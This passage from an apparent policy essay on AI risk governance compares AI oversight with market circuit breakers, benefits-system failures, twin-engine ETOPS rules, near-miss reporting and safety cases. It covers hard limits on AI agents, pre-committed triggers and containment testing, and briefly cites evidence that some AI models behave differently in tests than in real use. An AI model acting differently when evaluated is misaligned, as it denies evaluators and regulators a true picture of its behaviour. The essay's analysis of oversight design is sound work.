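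As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, which is Bostrom's point. But the rule then becomes less helpful, because almost any imagined danger would justify a safeguard. Guarding against a thousand of them at $10 million each would cost $10 billion, and some of the safeguards would introduce new faults. It is therefore reasonable to ask for some evidence for even a very small p, such as a test showing that the system could cause the harm.

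### When failures teach safely

Five conditions determine how much harm a failure does before people can learn from it. A failure is bounded if something caps the damage. It is visible if someone with the power to act notices it soon, and attributable if that person can trace it to the system. It is reversible if the victims can get back what they lost. It is slow to spread if people have time to stop it before it does most of its harm.

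The scores below are judgements made with hindsight, and some could reasonably differ. For example, Knight's loss fell mostly on Knight, so it was bounded in that sense, but no control capped it.

| Case | Bounded | Visible | Attributable | Reversible | Slow to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1987 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
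| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Robodebt | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| MiDAS, Michigan | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Horizon | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exam grades, England | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

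The market failures were visible but fast, so markets need controls that act without waiting for a person. A benefits agency gains more from audits, published appeal decisions and other ways of alerting someone who can stop a mistake, because most of the failures in public administration were slow but hidden.

Speed mattered less for England's exam grades because the other four conditions held. Horizon's errors spread slowly, but none of the other conditions held, so the extra time did not help.

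### Which decisions AI could take early

Whether an AI system meets the conditions depends more on the decision it makes than on how capable it is. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent grant refunds of up to £50 each and £5,000 a day. The cap limits the daily loss, and a log of the agent's decisions lets staff trace mistakes. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who gets money by mistake will probably keep quiet, so the shop also has to check a sample of the refunds. If it checks weekly, the agent can lose at most £35,000 between checks.

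An automated agent should not decide alone that a benefit claimant has committed fraud. The claimant may have no records to answer with, and a later refund does not make up for losing a home. Letting software only choose whom to investigate is safer, but it can also do serious harm if the investigation is harsh, as happened with the Dutch risk model.

A similar distinction applies in software development. An agent that edits a copy of a program can do little damage because a programmer can discard the copy, but one that can delete the company's only customer records meets none of the conditions except perhaps visibility.

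When copies of one AI model make decisions, their errors can be more widespread and harder to notice than human errors. If one benefits officer in a hundred misunderstands a rule, about 1 percent of the claims under that rule go wrong, and a colleague may notice the odd results. If 100 copies of one model do the work and the model misunderstands the rule, every claim under it goes wrong in the same way, so none looks odd.

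A second copy is also a poor checker. If two independent reviewers each miss 5 percent of mistakes, only 0.25 percent get past both. If the second is a copy that misses the same mistakes as the first, 5 percent still get through. Perrow lists this kind of shared dependence among the features of complex systems, and Short similarly qualifies Wildavsky's faith in backups, which work only if the original and the backup fail independently.

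Wildavsky's argument counts against rapid adoption when most banks and agencies rely on the same few models. He trusted trial and error partly because many different people would be trying different things, but these institutions would be running one large trial instead of many small ones. By his reasoning, a regulator might limit how much of an industry runs on a single model, just as he would have limited nuclear power.

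### General limits first

A general limit might cap the money an AI agent can spend, the number of actions it can take in an hour, or the computers it can reach. The limit has to be in separate software that the agent cannot change.

The best evidence for general limits comes from trading, where automatic blocks stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order. OpenAI's isolation rules are too recent to have much of a track record.

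Limits tend to weaken over time. Firms loosen them when they get in the way, as Citigroup did during the Covid-19 pandemic with one control, which it then forgot to review. Limits also go out of date, as the 250-point circuit breaker did while the Dow rose. A limit on each agent can also become inadequate as the number of agents grows.

### Widening authority on a record: twin-engine airliners

Twin-engine airliners gained permission in stages to fly long routes over the ocean, as their engines proved reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, and its *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-42B* (2007) traces the limits on these flights to 1936, when the operator of a plane with two piston engines had to show that suitable airfields lay at least every 100 miles along its route. The FAA later required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate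 airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine.

The FAA let twin-engine airliners fly routes up to 75 minutes from a diversion airport in the Caribbean in 1977, then extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that put these permissions into regulations, describes the requirements. A combination of aircraft and engine was normally expected to have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours. The limit on in-flight engine shutdowns was about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes. A combination that met only the 120-minute limit could move up to 180 minutes after a year of 120-minute flights, if the manufacturer could show that its repairs would bring the rate down to 0.02.

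By a rough calculation, 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours might be low enough. A twin-engine airliner accumulates 20 engine-hours on a ten-hour flight, so about one flight in 2,500 would lose an engine. The chance that the other engine also stops during the next three hours is about 6 in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, both engines stop on roughly one flight in 40 million.

The figure of 250,000 engine-hours also makes sense, because an engine would have about five shutdowns in that time at the stricter rate and about twelve at the looser rate. That is enough to give some idea of which rate it is achieving.

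Beyond engine reliability, the FAA required an airliner to have at least three independent electrical generators and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The FAA calls its approach "preclude and protect", meaning airlines should prevent emergency diversions and also make sure people survive any that happen. It also limits maintenance on both engines during the same visit, because a mechanic who makes a mistake on one engine may repeat it on the other.

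After granting approval, the FAA kept monitoring the shutdown rate across the world's fleet. If the rate rose too high, it asked the manufacturers for a remedy and could withdraw the approval. This part of the scheme would be the easiest for users of AI to copy. A shop could let its refund agent handle larger sums after a good record and automatically lower the limit if checks found too many mistakes.

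Extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit, but engines were improving anyway and there is no comparison group.

In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus with 306 people on board lost both engines over the Atlantic and glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. A wrongly fitted part had caused a fuel leak, and the crew unknowingly fed fuel from the good side into the leak. The excellent record of individual engines had little bearing on a fault that could starve both engines of fuel.

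The industry had commercial reasons to want longer routes and kept asking for them. The FAA dropped a 15 percent extension to the 120-minute limit in 1988, brought it back in 1994, and in 2000 allowed 207 minutes on some North Pacific flights. Approval had originally depended on a record in service, but with the Boeing 777 the FAA also began to accept design work and testing in place of that record. It still required extra reporting for aircraft approved early.

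The scheme also drew attention to gaps in the rules for aircraft that people already trusted. Airliners with three or four engines had to carry enough oxygen for a loss of cabin pressure, but not the extra fuel to reach an airport afterwards at low altitude. Of 73 pressure losses at cruising altitude on one manufacturer's airliners between 1980 and 2000, 33 involved aircraft with more than two engines. In 2007 the FAA applied most of the extended-flight rules to passenger flights by these aircraft too.

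A reliability record will be harder to build for AI models than for aircraft engines. An engine type changes slowly, and every airline reports shutdowns, which are easy to define. An AI model may be replaced within months, and its record on easy tasks shows little about how it will do on hard ones. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions, someone has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no such mistake, then do the same for each new version of the model.

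### Triggers chosen in advance

A trigger commits people to a response before they know how much they will have to give up. Market circuit breakers are the most reliable example because they stop trading without anyone having to decide. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, which delayed Astra, also worked to some extent.

A company that writes its own trigger can change it later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Airlines could not change theirs, because the FAA chose the permitted shutdown rate. A company could make its promise harder to break by announcing that any weakening will take effect only after, say, a year. It would then have to decide whether to weaken the promise before it knew which model the change would help.

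A trigger also needs to be measurable. The number of engine shutdowns is much clearer than the point at which a model becomes "critical", so an AI trigger leaves more room for argument when arguing does the most harm.

### Near misses and outside evaluators

People can learn from near misses without suffering a full failure. According to Perrow, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They caused no such disaster because of luck with things like the wind or the number of people nearby. Counting only disasters would have made American chemical plants look safe.

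Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003) argues that many disasters happened because organisations ignored earlier incidents, and proposes a formal system for learning from them. Aviation has had such a system since 1976. In 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, about six weeks after another airline's crew narrowly avoided the same mistake. Pilots now report errors to NASA instead of the FAA, and the FAA generally does not punish an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

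The scheme would probably receive far fewer reports without that protection. Reports achieve nothing if the people who receive them carry on anyway, as OpenAI did in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Financial Conduct Authority's new reporting rules should give some evidence of whether firms report AI near misses honestly.

Outside evaluators can ask questions that insiders prefer to avoid. SEC economists, for example, found weaknesses in the price bands that the exchanges' own assessment had played down. But an outsider's approval doesn't prove that a system is safe. American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic gas leak there in 1985. Perrow notes that they returned after the leak and called it "an accident waiting to happen". He adds that investigators look for faults at the site of an accident but rarely check how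 many other plants have the same faults and no accident.

Bank of England deputy governor Breeden noted evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A chemical plant cannot do this, although its managers can prepare for an inspection. AI evaluators therefore need records of real use as well as their own tests, but companies may resist sharing those records. An evaluator that depends on the company for fees or future contracts also has a reason to be lenient.

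### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The owner has to show why the system is safe, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous. Brundage found this burden of proof missing from OpenAI's post. For advanced AI, the company would have to make its case before the next stage of training or testing, since a model can do damage long before its release.

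Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, four years after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The regulator must accept the safety case before a platform may operate. Supporters credit the system with making the industry safer, although other changes after Piper Alpha make the system's own effect hard to measure.

An AI company would have less to put in its safety case than an oil company, because engineers understand how gas burns much better than anyone understands why a model behaves as it does. The most convincing argument for now would probably be that the model is contained, so it could do little harm outside the test even if it tried. To support that argument, the company would need people to test the barriers by trying to get through them.

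A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that 30 years of successful flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if its models had caused no trouble for a year.
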